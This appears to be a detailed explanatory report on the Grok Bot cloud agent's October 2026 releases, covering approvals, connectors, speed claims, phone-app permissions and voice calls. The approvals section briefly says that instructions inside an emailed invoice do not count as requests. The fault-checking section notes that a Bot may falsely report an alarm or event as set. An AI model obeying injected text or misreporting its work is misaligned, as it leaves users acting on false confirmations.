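# Grok Bot's October 2026 update: phone apps, voice calls, messages and speed

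## What Grok Bot is and how it works

Grok Bot is an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer in the cloud. Its makers opened it to a first group of subscribers on 11 August 2026. In October, several releases made it faster, improved its voice calls, and let it read messages on the social network X and use apps on iOS and Android phones.

Those makers work for Elon Musk's AI company, whose name changes can confuse anyone looking up the product. Musk launched it as xAI in 2023 (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026) and later merged it into the rocket company SpaceX, where it was called SpaceXAI. On 4 October 2026, months after that merger, he announced that it would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) linked the change to President Donald Trump's call to replace the term "artificial intelligence"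 with "super intelligence". Musk set no date for the switch, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), but the company's documentation used the new name by 12 November. Some older pages now use it too. For example, an account of customer support by SpaceXSI (2026) is dated 22 September, before Musk announced the name. This report calls the company SpaceXSI from here on, whatever the period, except in the names of documents it published as SpaceXAI.

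### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. If a user asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot can explain the payment terms or draft a reply, leaving the rest to the user. An agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice and enter the amount in the accounting system. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) drew attention to the authority this gives an agent, which may inherit access to customer records and email when it signs in to business systems.

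Grok Bot is the product, and a Bot is one agent inside it, usually with one kind of job, such as expenses or recruiting. The user names each Bot and sends a first message setting out its job, its sources and the limits on what it may do. The sidebar lists Bots rather than the past conversations that most AI products show, because the designers wanted users to come back to the same agent the next day, according to SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). The designers set a practical limit of roughly 50 Bots per account. Grok, the company's chatbot, is a separate app.

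### One job from start to finish

SpaceXAI's staff use an operations Bot to process invoices that arrive by email, according to the company's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). A user might write, "Find this month's invoice from the printer in my Gmail, enter it on our accounting site, prepare the payment, and ask me before you pay."

The app on the user's phone or laptop handles little more than chat and approvals. It sends the request to servers run by Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that is now part of SpaceXSI. Those servers choose an AI model to direct the work, which runs on the cloud computer, a remote machine with a browser, a command line and file storage. The cloud computer keeps running when the user shuts the laptop. It is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger one, and Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes hardware-level separation between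 users' machines.

The Bot first needs the invoice. If the user has connected Gmail, the Bot searches the mailbox and reads the message. Then it opens the accounting site, where it has to sign in, and SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* gives the order in which it tries:

1. a login in Vault, Grok Bot's own store for logins and payment cards;
2. a password manager that the user has connected, such as 1Password;
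3. a Secure Form, in which the user types the login.

Vault and the Secure Form put the password into the page without passing it to the model. If the site emails a one-time code, the Bot can fetch it from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. The user handles single sign-on, passkeys, bank card checks and any CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) that the Bot fails to pass. To do this, the user chooses "Take over", completes the step on the Bot's screen, presses "I'm done" and tells the Bot to continue. The browser normally stays signed in, so next month's invoice may not require any of these steps.

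Once in, the Bot uses the site by clicking and typing. The user can watch on a small preview of the screen, or close the app and let the Bot keep working.

Before an action runs, a check called Auto Review decides whether to allow it or ask the user first. Most actions run without a question. For the others, the chat shows an approval card with the proposed action and its details, here the payee and the amount, and the user allows it once, allows it always or denies it. After a denial, the Bot does not try that action again until the user sends another message. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* states that only the user's own messages count as requests, so a line in the emailed invoice demanding immediate payment should not count as one. But Auto Review is an AI model and can misjudge. A user who wants to approve every payment can add an "Ask first" rule, which always stops matching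 actions for approval, and should keep payment cards out of Vault, because a card saved there fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time.

When a job begins with a chat message, its approval card stays open until the user answers it or sends a new message. A card from a job that started in the background expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot does not take the action.

When the Bot finishes, it posts its result in the chat, with any files or links. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends asking for a report that separates completed work, actions awaiting approval and open questions. This is good advice for any task involving money, because sending "Stop now" halts the work but does not reverse the steps already taken.

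### Websites and connectors

The invoice job used both of the routes by which a Bot can reach an outside service. It read the email through a connector, a link to the service's software interface, and it worked the accounting site through the browser as a person would. (SpaceXSI's menus now call connectors "apps", under "Connect apps". They are separate from the apps on a phone.)

Where a connector exists, it is usually the better choice. SpaceXSI describes connectors as more reliable than clicking through a website. The access tokens, the digital keys that keep an account connected, stay on Cursor's servers, not on the cloud computer. However, each connector has a fixed set of functions and can do no more than the user's own account can. The Gmail connector can search, read, draft, send and label mail, in one mailbox at a time. The Google Calendar connector can create and change events but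 cannot add a Zoom link. The connector for Microsoft Power BI, a reporting tool, is read-only.

The Bot uses the browser for services that have no connector and for functions that a connector leaves out. SpaceXSI emphasized this at the launch, because plenty of office software has no interface for other programs to use. The browser is less reliable than a connector, though, because a site may block automated visitors, refuse traffic from cloud computers or end the session after a few minutes. When a site refuses the cloud computer, the user can sign in by hand on the Bot's screen or switch on a setting that routes the traffic through the user's own desktop, so that the site receives an ordinary home or office connection.

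To set up a connector, the user opens "Connect apps", adds the service and signs in on the provider's page within about ten minutes. If a Bot reports that an app is missing, the first thing to check is whether the service shows "Needs auth", which means the user still has to sign in. For work accounts, the company's Google or Microsoft administrator may have to approve the connection first, and retrying will not bypass this. Some connections were broken in November. Authorizing Zoom from the desktop app failed with error 4700, and SpaceXSI offered no workaround.

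### Memory, routines and several Bots

A Bot stores the user's lasting preferences, the background to its role and summaries of earlier work. This lets an expenses Bot keep following a rule it received in August, such as which cost code to use for the printer's invoices. Each Bot keeps its own conversations and learned role, but all of a user's Bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. The user can see what a Bot has stored by asking it, "What do you remember about me?" SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* advises users to have the Bot check the current source instead of relying on memory when a decision matters. Paying a supplier is one example, because the Bot may have stored old bank details.

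A routine is a saved sequence of steps that a Bot can repeat. At the launch, SpaceXSI described teaching one by demonstration, with the user doing the job once while the Bot follows along and saves the steps. In the later documentation, a "skill" is the instructions for how to do the task, and a "routine" sets when one Bot runs it, either on a schedule or after an event such as a Slack message. For the invoices, the skill would hold the steps on the accounting site and the routine would start them every weekday at eight.

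SpaceXSI's launch post and its manuals differ on how far to trust a demonstrated workflow. The post quoted a salesperson, Bennett, who had demonstrated a workflow once and now trusted it "to run forever" without reviewing the output. Cursor treats a demonstrated workflow as a draft. The recording lasts at most ten minutes, and the user is supposed to add rules for failures and approvals, then try the workflow on safe input before scheduling it. The "Test" button does real work, so a careless test of the invoice routine could change real records. A better example for new users than Bennett's is SpaceXSI's own customer support, where the company began by limiting Grok Bot to internal notes and requiring human approval for every change.

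Several Bots can divide a job. One might watch the inbox and pass each invoice to another that handles the accounts. Some users give all their instructions to a "chief of staff" Bot, which directs specialist Bots. Bots message each other directly or work in a group chat of two to six. Cursor warns that parallel handoffs produce duplicate work and recommends naming one owner for each stage.

All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, with the same files, browser sessions and logins, although launch coverage and some of SpaceXSI's own writing gave the impression that each Bot has a computer to itself. Only the screens are separate. Sharing a computer makes it easy for Bots to hand work to one another, but it also means that giving invoices and social media to separate Bots does not keep the social media Bot out of the accounts.

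### Where it came from

SpaceXAI says Grok Bot began as an internal prototype and "took off across the company", with teams making Bots for sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes. Cursor played a large part in it. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* cites the site's July report that Cursor was building a general-purpose office agent codenamed Sand. In June, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor's administrator manual still reserves setting names that begin with "SAND_" for the cloud computer's own software, which suggests that Grok Bot grew at least partly out of Sand.

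Hall reported in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app from SpaceXAI* (2026) that SpaceXAI and Cursor released the app together on 11 August, while they were still merging. Cursor formally joined three days later. The beta ran on Mac, Windows, Linux and iOS, with Android to follow, and only subscribers to three of the more expensive plans could use it. Users sign in with a Cursor account, and deleting Grok Bot means deleting that account.

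The day after the launch, eWeek found no published documentation on how Grok Bot handled credentials, logged its actions or decided what needed approval. SpaceXAI has since filled many of those gaps, and the sign-in and approval rules described above come from pages it updated in November. Grok Bot was still in early beta on 20 September, when *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) explained how to try it. Copes's developer's guide, *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, treats it as out of beta but warns that access rules, prices and usage limits still change often.

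### The models behind it

At first, Grok Bot ran only on SpaceXSI's own models. On 7 October, Musk wrote that SpaceX would now use "the best back end model for any given task", including competitors' models. He named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. As Constantin pointed out, Musk did not say which tasks would go to which model.

SpaceXSI has not said since. Grok Bot picks a model for each request, doesn't let users choose one and does not show which one it used. Usage records list everything as Grok Bot usage. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, the mix of models can change over time, and a company's list of approved models in Cursor does not apply to Grok Bot. If the invoice routine works in October but works less well in November, the user cannot tell whether a different model is the cause. A firm that has ruled out a particular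 AI supplier can enforce that choice only by checking SpaceXSI's list of outside data processors and not using Grok Bot if the supplier is on it.

Coding is a partial exception. When Grok Bot hands a task to one of Cursor's coding agents without naming a model, the agent uses the default model set in the user's Cursor account, according to a reply to HarryMunro's *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection* on Cursor's forum.

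## What the October releases added and how much faster they made it

The "October update" was at least four releases spread over about two weeks. The table lists them in order, along with two earlier features they built on and the version that followed in November.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 29 August | Users could connect an X account |
| September | Voice calls first appeared |
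| About 7 October | Bots could search and monitor X |
| 16 October | Speed and design release |
| 19 October (date of the report) | Support for the iPhone's Action Button |
| 22 October (date of the announcement) | Bots could use apps on the phone |
| Probably 11 November | Version 1.0 |

The dates for the Action Button and the phone apps are the days the news appeared, so a particular phone may have received either feature earlier or later. Access to X messages also arrived in October.

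The October releases extended Grok Bot's existing connection to X. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), part of a site that logs software changes, recorded a "tighter X integration" on 29 August, and Bots could already search X through a connected account. Voice calls were about a month old when the October releases made them faster, so someone who gave up on slow calls in September has a reason to try them again.

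The faster calls may be partly due to Grok Voice 3.0, a speech model that SpaceXSI released to developers on 14 October, two days before the speed release. Software set to use the company's latest voice model switched to it automatically, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026). But the notes do not mention Grok Bot's calls, so the link is a guess based on the timing.

### Checking whether a feature has arrived

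SpaceXSI keeps several public lists of changes, and the one to check for Grok Bot features is the app's own changelog. The *Release Notes* are for programmers who build on the company's models, and the only entry about Grok Bot in the 13 November edition is its launch in August. The news page of SpaceXSI (2026) has posts from mid-October about a new subscription and the new voice model, but none about any of the four October releases. A feature may therefore exist even if neither of these pages mentions it.

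To check a claimed feature, a user can:

1. Find it in the app's changelog, and note the version number and the type of device.
2. Find the installed version. A Mac shows it under "About" in the app's menu, and an iPhone lists it in Settings, under General and then iPhone Storage.
3. Compare the two numbers part by part, from the left. Each part is a whole number, so version 0.44 is later than version 0.5.
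4. Try the feature on something harmless.

An app can contain a feature that its makers have not yet switched on. On 6 September, Tech Dev Notes logged a pre-release desktop build, numbered 0.44.0-pre.17, that included "combined computer use", off by default. It also labelled the build "dogfood", meaning a version that a company's own staff try out first. A screenshot from such a build, or a feature name found in its code, is evidence of what the company is working on, but not that customers have it.

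Version numbers also climb quickly. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Extra* (2026) put the public desktop version at 0.27.0 and the test version at 0.28.0 on 26 August. Eleven days later the test version was 0.44.0. Reviews of Grok Bot are therefore hard to use unless they give a date or version.

The version number is a poor guide to speed because most of the work happens on Cursor's servers and on the cloud computer. The company can change both without updating the app on the user's phone.

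### Why computer tasks are slow

Agents that click and type, as Grok Bot does in a browser, generally work in a loop. Suppose a Bot has to enter the amount of the printer's invoice on the accounting site:

1. **Look.** The software captures an image of the screen and sends it to the AI model, along with the goal and a record of the steps so far.
2. **Decide.** The model works out where the amount field is and chooses an action, such as clicking on it.
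3. **Act.** The cloud computer carries out the click, and the page responds.
4. **Check.** The software captures the screen again, and the model judges whether the cursor is now in the field. If a pop-up has covered it, the model has to deal with that first.

Typing the amount and pressing "Save" each take another turn of the loop. An agent may have to wait for the model at each step of a task that a person does in a few seconds.

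*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measured agents' delays on a standard set of tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. Agents could take tens of minutes on jobs that take a person a few minutes. Most of the time went on calls to large AI models to plan the next step or review the last one. Late steps in a job could take three times as long as early ones, because the record that the model had to read kept growing. Even the highest-scoring agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the job needed.

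These were agents from 2025, and Grok Bot was not among them, so the figures may not carry over. But they show that an agent can get faster by making each step quicker or by taking fewer steps, and that the two gains multiply. A Bot that needs 60 steps of nine seconds each takes nine minutes to do a job. If it learns to do the job in 30 steps of six seconds each, it takes three minutes, so it can become three times as fast without a model that thinks three times as fast.

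Since May, SpaceXSI has sold developers tools that speed up an agent's steps. One shortens the record of a long conversation, so the model has less text to process before it answers. Another keeps a single connection open between the agent and the model, which reduces the delay when an agent makes many requests. In September the company released Grok 4.7, which it advertises as twice as fast as "comparable models", a claim that does not compare it with the previous Grok model. Any of these could have contributed to the October speedup, but the company's notes do not link them to it.

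Faster computer use speeds up only the part of a job that uses the screen. Searching Gmail through its connector involves no screenshots or clicking, so a threefold speedup in computer use would not make that search faster.

### The claimed gains

The claims circulating about October, that Grok Bot does computer tasks three times faster and replies in less than half the time, come from a user's post. Neither figure is on SpaceXSI's news page or in its developer notes, and nobody seems to have published independent timings.

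The user may have copied the numbers from a company notice, but their meaning is unclear without a list of the tasks, the number of runs and the earlier version used as the baseline, none of which is given. "Three times faster" could be the average over hundreds of jobs or the best result from a handful. The reply time could run until the first words appear or until the answer is complete, which can be much later for a long answer. The most important omission is the failure rate, because an agent can save time by checking its work less often and make more mistakes as a result.

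Suppose both figures are right. Here is what they would do to an invented job that used to take 12 minutes:

| Part of the job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using the computer | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Replying in the chat | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Waiting for the user's approval | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **Total** | **12 minutes** | **5 minutes** |

The whole job becomes 2.4 times faster, not three times, because replies speed up less than computer use and the wait for approval stays the same. Even if computer use took no time, the job would still take two minutes.

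Other jobs would speed up much less. If the user is in a meeting and takes ten minutes to approve the payment, the total would fall from 21 minutes to 14, which is 1.5 times as fast. A 12-minute job that spends seven minutes on connectors, two on the computer, two on replies and one on approval would still take nearly ten minutes, or about 1.2 times as fast.

The extra speed most helps users who are waiting for a Bot to finish a long job on a website that has no connector. It hardly matters for a routine that runs before the user wakes up, unless the Bot also becomes more reliable.

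### A test that users can run

Users can't bring back the September version of Grok Bot for a speed comparison by installing an old app, because so much of it runs on the company's machines. Someone who was already giving a Bot the same job each week in September can use the chat to compare its start and finish times before and after the update. Everyone else can time the current version and repeat the test after the next update advertised as faster.

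The job should be one that the Bot can repeat without changing anything, such as finding five old invoices on the accounting site and listing their amounts. The user should know the right answers in advance. Then:

1. Write one prompt and use it word for word every time. Sign in to the site beforehand, so that a login doesn't slow down one run and not another.
2. Note the date, the time and the app version.
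3. Run the job ten times, creating a new Bot for each run. A Bot that remembers the last attempt may be quicker for that reason alone.
4. Start the clock when sending the prompt, and stop it when the result arrives or the Bot gives up. Record any wait for approval separately.
5. Count a run as a success only if every amount is right and the user did not have to step in.
6. After the update, do the same again.

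In the desktop app, an icon in the title bar turns purple while the cloud computer is active, according to SpaceXAI, so the user can time computer use separately from the rest of a task. Hovering over the Bot's avatar shows its current action. Timing the work with a clock is more reliable than judging it by feel. The designers found that people wanted to see the Bot's steps mainly for reassurance that it was still working, and an October release that changed the design along with the speed could have made the same wait feel shorter.

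The figure to compare is the total time for all ten runs divided by the number of successes. If ten runs took 120 minutes before the update and nine succeeded, each correct result took about 13 minutes. If ten runs took 50 minutes after the update but five failed, each correct result took ten minutes. The Bot would then be 2.4 times faster per attempt but only 1.3 times faster per correct result. The second figure would still overstate the gain, because it leaves out the time the user spends finding and fixing mistakes.

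It also helps to write down where each failed run went wrong. If four of five failures happen on the same pop-up, a line in the instructions may fix them. In its customer support, SpaceXSI went further and added a trace (a step-by-step record) and an evaluation to every run so that staff could see where the Bot had gone wrong.

Ten runs are enough to detect a threefold change in speed if the times don't vary wildly, but too few to show whether a small change in reliability is real, because a drop from nine successes to eight could easily be luck.

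Users also can't tell from the test what caused a change. The accounting site may have become faster, or Grok Bot may have switched to a different model. Musk's announcement about competitors' models came nine days before the speed release, so a user who timed the same job in September and late October may have been timing two different models. This is only a minor drawback for someone deciding whether to use the product, because they need to know how long the job takes now, but it means a good result may not last.

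### Version 1.0

Grok Bot left beta with version 1.0 in November, most likely on 11 November, US time. SpaceXSI's announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), is dated 2 November, which is probably wrong. *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, appeared at 11:26 a.m. on 12 November and reported that the launch took place in the early hours of that day, when it was still 11 November in the United States. A copy of SpaceXSI's news page from 3 November also has no entry for version 1.0, though this is weaker evidence because a stored copy can be out of date.

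Much of the release was about teams. Users can share Bots with particular colleagues or groups and bring them into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. Bots can also offer to do work nobody has assigned them, such as following up on an unfinished task.

SpaceXSI says Bots are now "faster and more reliable" at using the browser and completing complex work, including documents and presentations, but it gives no figures for speed or reliability. It also says Bots need fewer resources, which matters for how long a subscription's allowance lasts.

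The company says it has made these improvements since the beta began in August. The comparison therefore includes the October releases, and some or all of the gain may be the one users had already noticed on 16 October. Adding a further speedup for version 1.0 to October's threefold figure could count the same gain twice. The mention of reliability is welcome because the October figures left it out, but the company gives no success rate that a buyer could check.

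Updates have continued at a similar pace. By 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) had relayed reports of version 1.3.0, which lets a Bot in Slack hand work to another Bot and return the result to the same conversation. It also relayed reports that SpaceXSI was testing several variants of an unreleased model, Grok 4.8, through Grok Bot. If so, timings from November may come from a different model than the one a new subscriber gets.

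## Connecting Grok Bot to the apps on a phone

When SpaceXSI announced in October that Bots could use apps on iPhones and Android phones, it published a picture of six functions, each with its own Allow button. *Grok Bot Can Now Use Your iPhone's Apps, but Not iMessage Yet* (Blake, 2026) recorded the wording beside each button. Three weeks later, the company's guide for phone users described more limited access, with no Messages function. Bots could look up contacts but not add them, and two of the other functions worked only on iPhones.

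That guide, *Grok Bot for Mobile*, is under the company's original name, xAI, because the documentation is still on xAI's website. SpaceXSI updated it on 11 November, and it is a more reliable source on what works than the picture. The table compares the guide with the picture and adds alarms, which are missing from the picture.

| Function | Promise in October | What a Bot can read | What a Bot can change | Phones |
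|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | "Read and send messages" | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| Location | "Find places near you" | The phone's current position | Nothing | Both |
| Calendar | "See your day and add events" | Events | Adds, changes and deletes events, but cannot change or delete repeating ones | Both |
| Home | "Control lights, locks and more" | Apple Home accessories | Lights, blinds, thermostats, locks, garage doors, security systems | iPhone |
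| Reminders | "Set and check reminders" | Reminders | Adds, changes, checks off and deletes reminders | iPhone |
| Contacts | "Find and add contacts" | Phone numbers, emails, addresses, birthdays | Nothing | Both |
| Alarms | None | On iPhone, the alarms and timers Grok Bot set | Sets alarms and timers; on iPhone, also cancels its own | Both |

A Bot puts new events in the phone's default calendar unless the user names another, so a work meeting can end up in a family calendar. It never invites anyone to an event, and it can't move repeating events, such as a weekly team meeting.

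Location gives the Bot a position but no address or place name, so the Bot has to look the position up elsewhere to find a nearby pharmacy, for example. The phone's location settings determine how precise the position is.

An alarm rings once, the next time the phone's clock shows the chosen time. On Friday night, a user can therefore ask for a 6 a.m. alarm for Saturday but not for the following Wednesday. Timers run for at most 24 hours.

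### The missing Messages function

A press article, *Grok Bot can now add events, set reminders* (Agarwal, 2026), repeated the promise about messages, listing Messages among the apps that Grok Bot could connect to. But when a user asked about iMessage, Apple's messaging service, the official Grok Bot account replied that "iMessage is not part of this update."

The reply did not rule out ordinary text messages or messages on Android. But the November guide lists no Messages function for either kind of phone, so access to messages is not a reason to subscribe. Blake relayed a summary of X posts that described people using the new feature to read messages, but those people may have meant X Chat, which Grok Bot had begun to support a few days earlier.

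SpaceXSI has not explained why the picture had a Messages button. The designers may have drawn it for Macs as well as phones. Blake reported a leak from an early build, dated 20 October, that referred to "Mac and iPhone apps" together. On 12 November, the Mac app gained a Messages connection that can read and send messages, according to *Grok Bot Can Now Read and Send Messages on Your Mac* (Quintet, 2026).

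Another possible explanation is that Grok Bot could once read an Android phone's notifications, which often contain the text of a new message. SpaceXSI removed that ability in version 1.18.0 of the Android app.

The limit may last on iPhones because Apple has long kept other companies' apps from reading iMessages. Anthropic's *Using Claude with iOS apps* describes a more modest arrangement, in which Claude helps draft a text for the user to review. Mac users can try the new connection on their computers, but Quintet cautions that it does not lift the iPhone restriction. A picture in the Mac announcement mistakenly shows Location's description under Calendar.

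### Differences between iPhone and Android

The October announcement covered iPhones and Android phones together without listing their functions separately, so an Android owner could reasonably have expected all six. It is unclear whether Reminders or Home ever worked on Android. The November guide lists both for iPhones only, and Home there means Apple's smart-home system.

Claude also manages reminders only on Apple devices and sets Android alarms through the phone's Clock app, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude with Android apps*. Grok Bot can do more with contacts, which Claude can't access directly on Apple or Android devices.

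Grok Bot can set alarms on both Android phones and iPhones. On Android, it hands the alarm to the Clock app, which does not confirm that the alarm was saved. The Bot therefore asks the user to check, and the user has to stop the alarm in the Clock app. On an iPhone, the Bot can list and cancel the alarms it set. This needs a newer version of iOS than the rest of Grok Bot, which runs on iOS 18 or later. Android phones need Android 9 or later.

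### How a Bot in the cloud reaches the phone

A Bot works on a computer in a data center. The Grok Bot app connects it to the calendar on the user's phone, so the user can ask, "What's on my calendar tomorrow?"

1. The app sends the question to Cursor's servers, which pass it to an AI model.
2. The model works out that it needs tomorrow's events and requests them.
3. The app on the phone reads the events through iOS or Android.
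4. The events go back to the model, which writes the answer.

xAI's *Teams and enterprises* confirms the first step. The other steps are an inference from the rule that a Bot can reach the phone only while Grok Bot is open on it. If this is right, any event or phone number the Bot reads leaves the phone, even when the user only wanted a quick answer.

The main practical limit is that the app must be open for a Bot to use the phone's apps. A Bot's cloud work continues after the user locks the phone, as Cursor's *Grok Bot is Now Live on Android* promised, but a Bot that needs the phone's calendar halfway through a job has to ask the user to open the app and try again. Phone apps also work only in a user's own chat with a Bot they own, not in group chats, in Slack or with a colleague's Team Bot.

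The phone's operating system adds a barrier that SpaceXSI doesn't control. iOS and Android block the app from reading contacts until the user gives permission, whatever the model outputs. But these permissions are broad. Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone* describes the Calendar permission simply as access to the calendar, so a user can't use it to let a Bot read events but not delete them. Access to contacts can be narrower, because the user can choose to share only some of them with Grok Bot.

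Finer control is only available in Grok Bot itself. Auto Review covers phone apps too, but it may allow a calendar change without asking the user. To make it ask before every calendar change, the user opens "Custom rules" in the Bot group of Grok Bot's settings, types "change or delete a calendar event", chooses "Ask first" and presses "Add Rule". If Auto Review is off, the rule has no effect, and the Bot uses any phone app it has permission for without asking, unless an employer has set a stricter limit.

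### Setting up the connection

It is best to connect one function at a time, so the user knows which one to look at if something goes wrong. Calendar is a good function to start with because it works on both systems and the result is easy to check.

1. Update Grok Bot from the App Store or Google Play. Open it and sign in with the account used on the desktop.
2. In Grok Bot's settings, open "Connect apps" and choose iPhone, iPad or Android next to "All".
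3. Tap "Allow" beside Calendar and accept the phone's own permission request. The button should now read "Allowed". If it reads "Denied", choose "Open Settings" and turn the permission on there.
4. Keep Grok Bot on the screen and ask what is on the calendar tomorrow. Then ask for an event called "Test" at 3 p.m.
5. Open the phone's own calendar app. Check that the event is there, at the right time and in the right calendar. Go back to Grok Bot, ask it to delete the event, and check again.
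6. Repeat the process for the next function, and turn off any permission that turns out not to be useful.

The check in the calendar app is worth the extra minute because a Bot's confirmation that it added an event may be wrong. Users can test Contacts by asking the Bot for a friend's birthday, and Home by having the Bot switch a lamp on and off before they try anything with a lock.

Users can also skip the permissions screen. The first time a Bot needs an app, the chat shows a card with an Allow button, and the user has to respond on the phone named on the card. The Bot waits up to five minutes. If the user gives permission after that but within the hour, the Bot may resume the request by itself.

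Android users can revoke a permission in the phone's Settings, under Security & Privacy, Privacy and then Permission manager, by choosing the type of permission and then Grok Bot. On an iPhone, the switches are on Grok Bot's page in the Settings app. Anyone who let an early Android version read notifications should remove that access too, under Notifications and then "Device & app notifications".

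A Google Calendar connector can still access the user's calendar events after the phone's Calendar permission is revoked, because its access is separate. To disconnect the connector, the user has to uninstall it in Grok Bot and, as SpaceXSI advises, revoke its authorization in the Google account.

### When a connector is better

Many people's phone calendars are stored online, with Google for example. For them, a connector is usually better because it does not need the phone. A routine that sends a summary of the day's meetings at 7 a.m. should use a connector, because with the phone's Calendar permission it would depend on the user having Grok Bot open at that time.

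The phone permission is better for a calendar that has no connector or exists only on the phone. It can also be convenient when the phone combines several accounts, such as work and family calendars. The phone permission is the obvious choice for location, alarms and Apple Home, since these are tied to the phone or the house.

If a Bot adds an event to the same calendar through both the connector and the phone, the user may see it twice. A request such as "Use the Google Calendar connector, not my phone" should reduce the risk.

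### Moving a dentist appointment

Suppose an iPhone user has a dentist appointment on Thursday and wants to move it to next week. The job needs three permissions, and the user has to do one step in person:

| Step | Permission | What the user should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The Bot finds the appointment and lists free afternoons next week | Calendar | It has found the right appointment |
| The Bot looks up the dentist's number | Contacts | The number is for the right practice |
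| The user calls and agrees on a new time | None | The practice has canceled the old time |
| The Bot moves the event | Calendar | The old and new times, before the change |
| The Bot sets a reminder for the evening before | Reminders | The date and time, in the Reminders app |

The first message could be, "Find my dentist appointment this week and the practice's phone number, and list my free afternoons next week. Don't change anything yet." Without the last sentence, the Bot might move the calendar event straight away, which would not change the booking at the dentist's.

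Calling the dentist puts Grok Bot in the background, where it can't reach the calendar. After the call, the user should return to the app and write, "They can do Tuesday at 2:30. Show me the old and new times and wait for my OK before you move it. Then remind me on Monday at 7 p.m." An "Ask first" rule for calendar changes would make the Bot stop for approval even if the user forgot to ask for it. The user should then check in the Calendar app that Thursday's appointment is gone and Tuesday's is there.

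This plan fails if the appointment is part of a series, such as a checkup every six months, because the Bot can't change repeating events. The user could move the appointment by hand, or the Bot could add a separate event for Tuesday and the user could then delete Thursday's.

Grok Bot can't set reminders on Android, so the last step has to be done differently there. An alarm won't work because Tuesday is more than 24 hours away. The simplest substitute is a second calendar event on Monday evening called "Dentist tomorrow, 2:30", with an alert that the user checks in the calendar app.

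If the practice takes bookings online, the Bot may also be able to do the user's step through the browser on its cloud computer. This needs no phone permission but may need the user's login for the booking site.

### Early faults and what to check

Blake reported mixed early results. Some users said they had set alarms by voice, but one tester called the experience "flaky". Alarms didn't work for that tester, and the Bot reported the iPhone as not connected. This evidence is thin, and nobody seems to have published a systematic test since. It is unclear whether SpaceXSI has fixed either fault. The November guide describes several conditions that would cause the same symptoms.

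An alarm can fail in two ways. The Bot may say that it can't set one, or it may say that it has when no alarm exists. The second is worse, because the user may find out only by oversleeping. These checks cover the likely causes:

- On an iPhone, look for Alarms under "This iPhone" in "Connect apps". If it isn't there, the phone probably needs a newer version of iOS.
- On Android, open the Clock app and look for the alarm.
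- Make sure the requested time is less than 24 hours away.
- Set a one-minute timer and wait for it to ring. This tests more than the Bot's word, though a timer that works doesn't prove that an alarm will.

Until a few alarms have rung on time, it is sensible to set the one for an early flight by hand.

When the Bot says that the phone isn't connected, the first thing to do is bring Grok Bot to the front of the screen and send the request again. A user typing on a laptop with the phone locked beside it will see this failure even if everything is working as designed. If it continues:

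- Check that the request is in a private chat with the user's own Bot.
- On the desktop, open Settings, then Computer and "Manage devices", and see whether the phone is "Online now".
- If Grok Bot is open on two phones, close it on the one that isn't needed. The Bot tries to use the phone that sent the message, but it may choose another that already has the permission.
- On a work account, open the phone's page under "Manage your devices" and look for "Tools on this device". If the employer has chosen "Never allow", no setting on the phone will help.

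If the phone is online, the app is open and the permission is set to "Allowed", the report is probably false. The user can tell SpaceXSI through "Send Feedback" in the app's settings. In the meantime, they can use the connector for a calendar stored online.

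## Using voice calls and messages

A voice call, labeled "voice chat" in the menus, is a live conversation with one Bot in the phone or desktop app. The Bot answers out loud and keeps listening until the user hangs up. Having a Bot telephone a business is a separate feature that became available in the United States by early November and has its own rules.

### How a voice call works

To start a call, the user opens the Bot's chat and chooses the waveform button beside the message box. The button shows only when the box is empty, so a half-written message hides it. Suppose someone walking to the station wants to dispute a late fee on the printer's invoice:

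1. The user asks, "What did we agree with the printer about late fees?"
2. The Bot searches earlier chats and starts to answer.
3. The user cuts in: "No, the agreement from September." The Bot stops and looks again.
4. The user asks for an email disputing the fee and hangs up.
5. The Bot posts the draft in the chat, next to a card with the length of the call and a full transcript.

A video that Musk shared on 30 September shows both the search and the handling of interruptions, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). xAI's *Grok Bot* explains that a spoken request starts work just as a typed one does. A careless remark on a call can therefore have the same consequences as a careless message.

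xAI's *Message and collaborate* lists several limits. Only one call can run at a time, and calls don't work in group chats. If the connection drops, the app tries to reconnect by itself. But on a phone, an incoming phone call ends the voice call for good, and the user has to start a new one. During a call, the user can change the Bot's voice, speed and language, or open the transcript and read along. Reading along is useful when the conversation turns to names or amounts.

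### What October improved

SpaceXSI promised faster calls with better memory in its October releases. The memory claim is hard to assess because bots could already search earlier chats during calls in September, and SpaceXSI does not seem to have described what changed after that.

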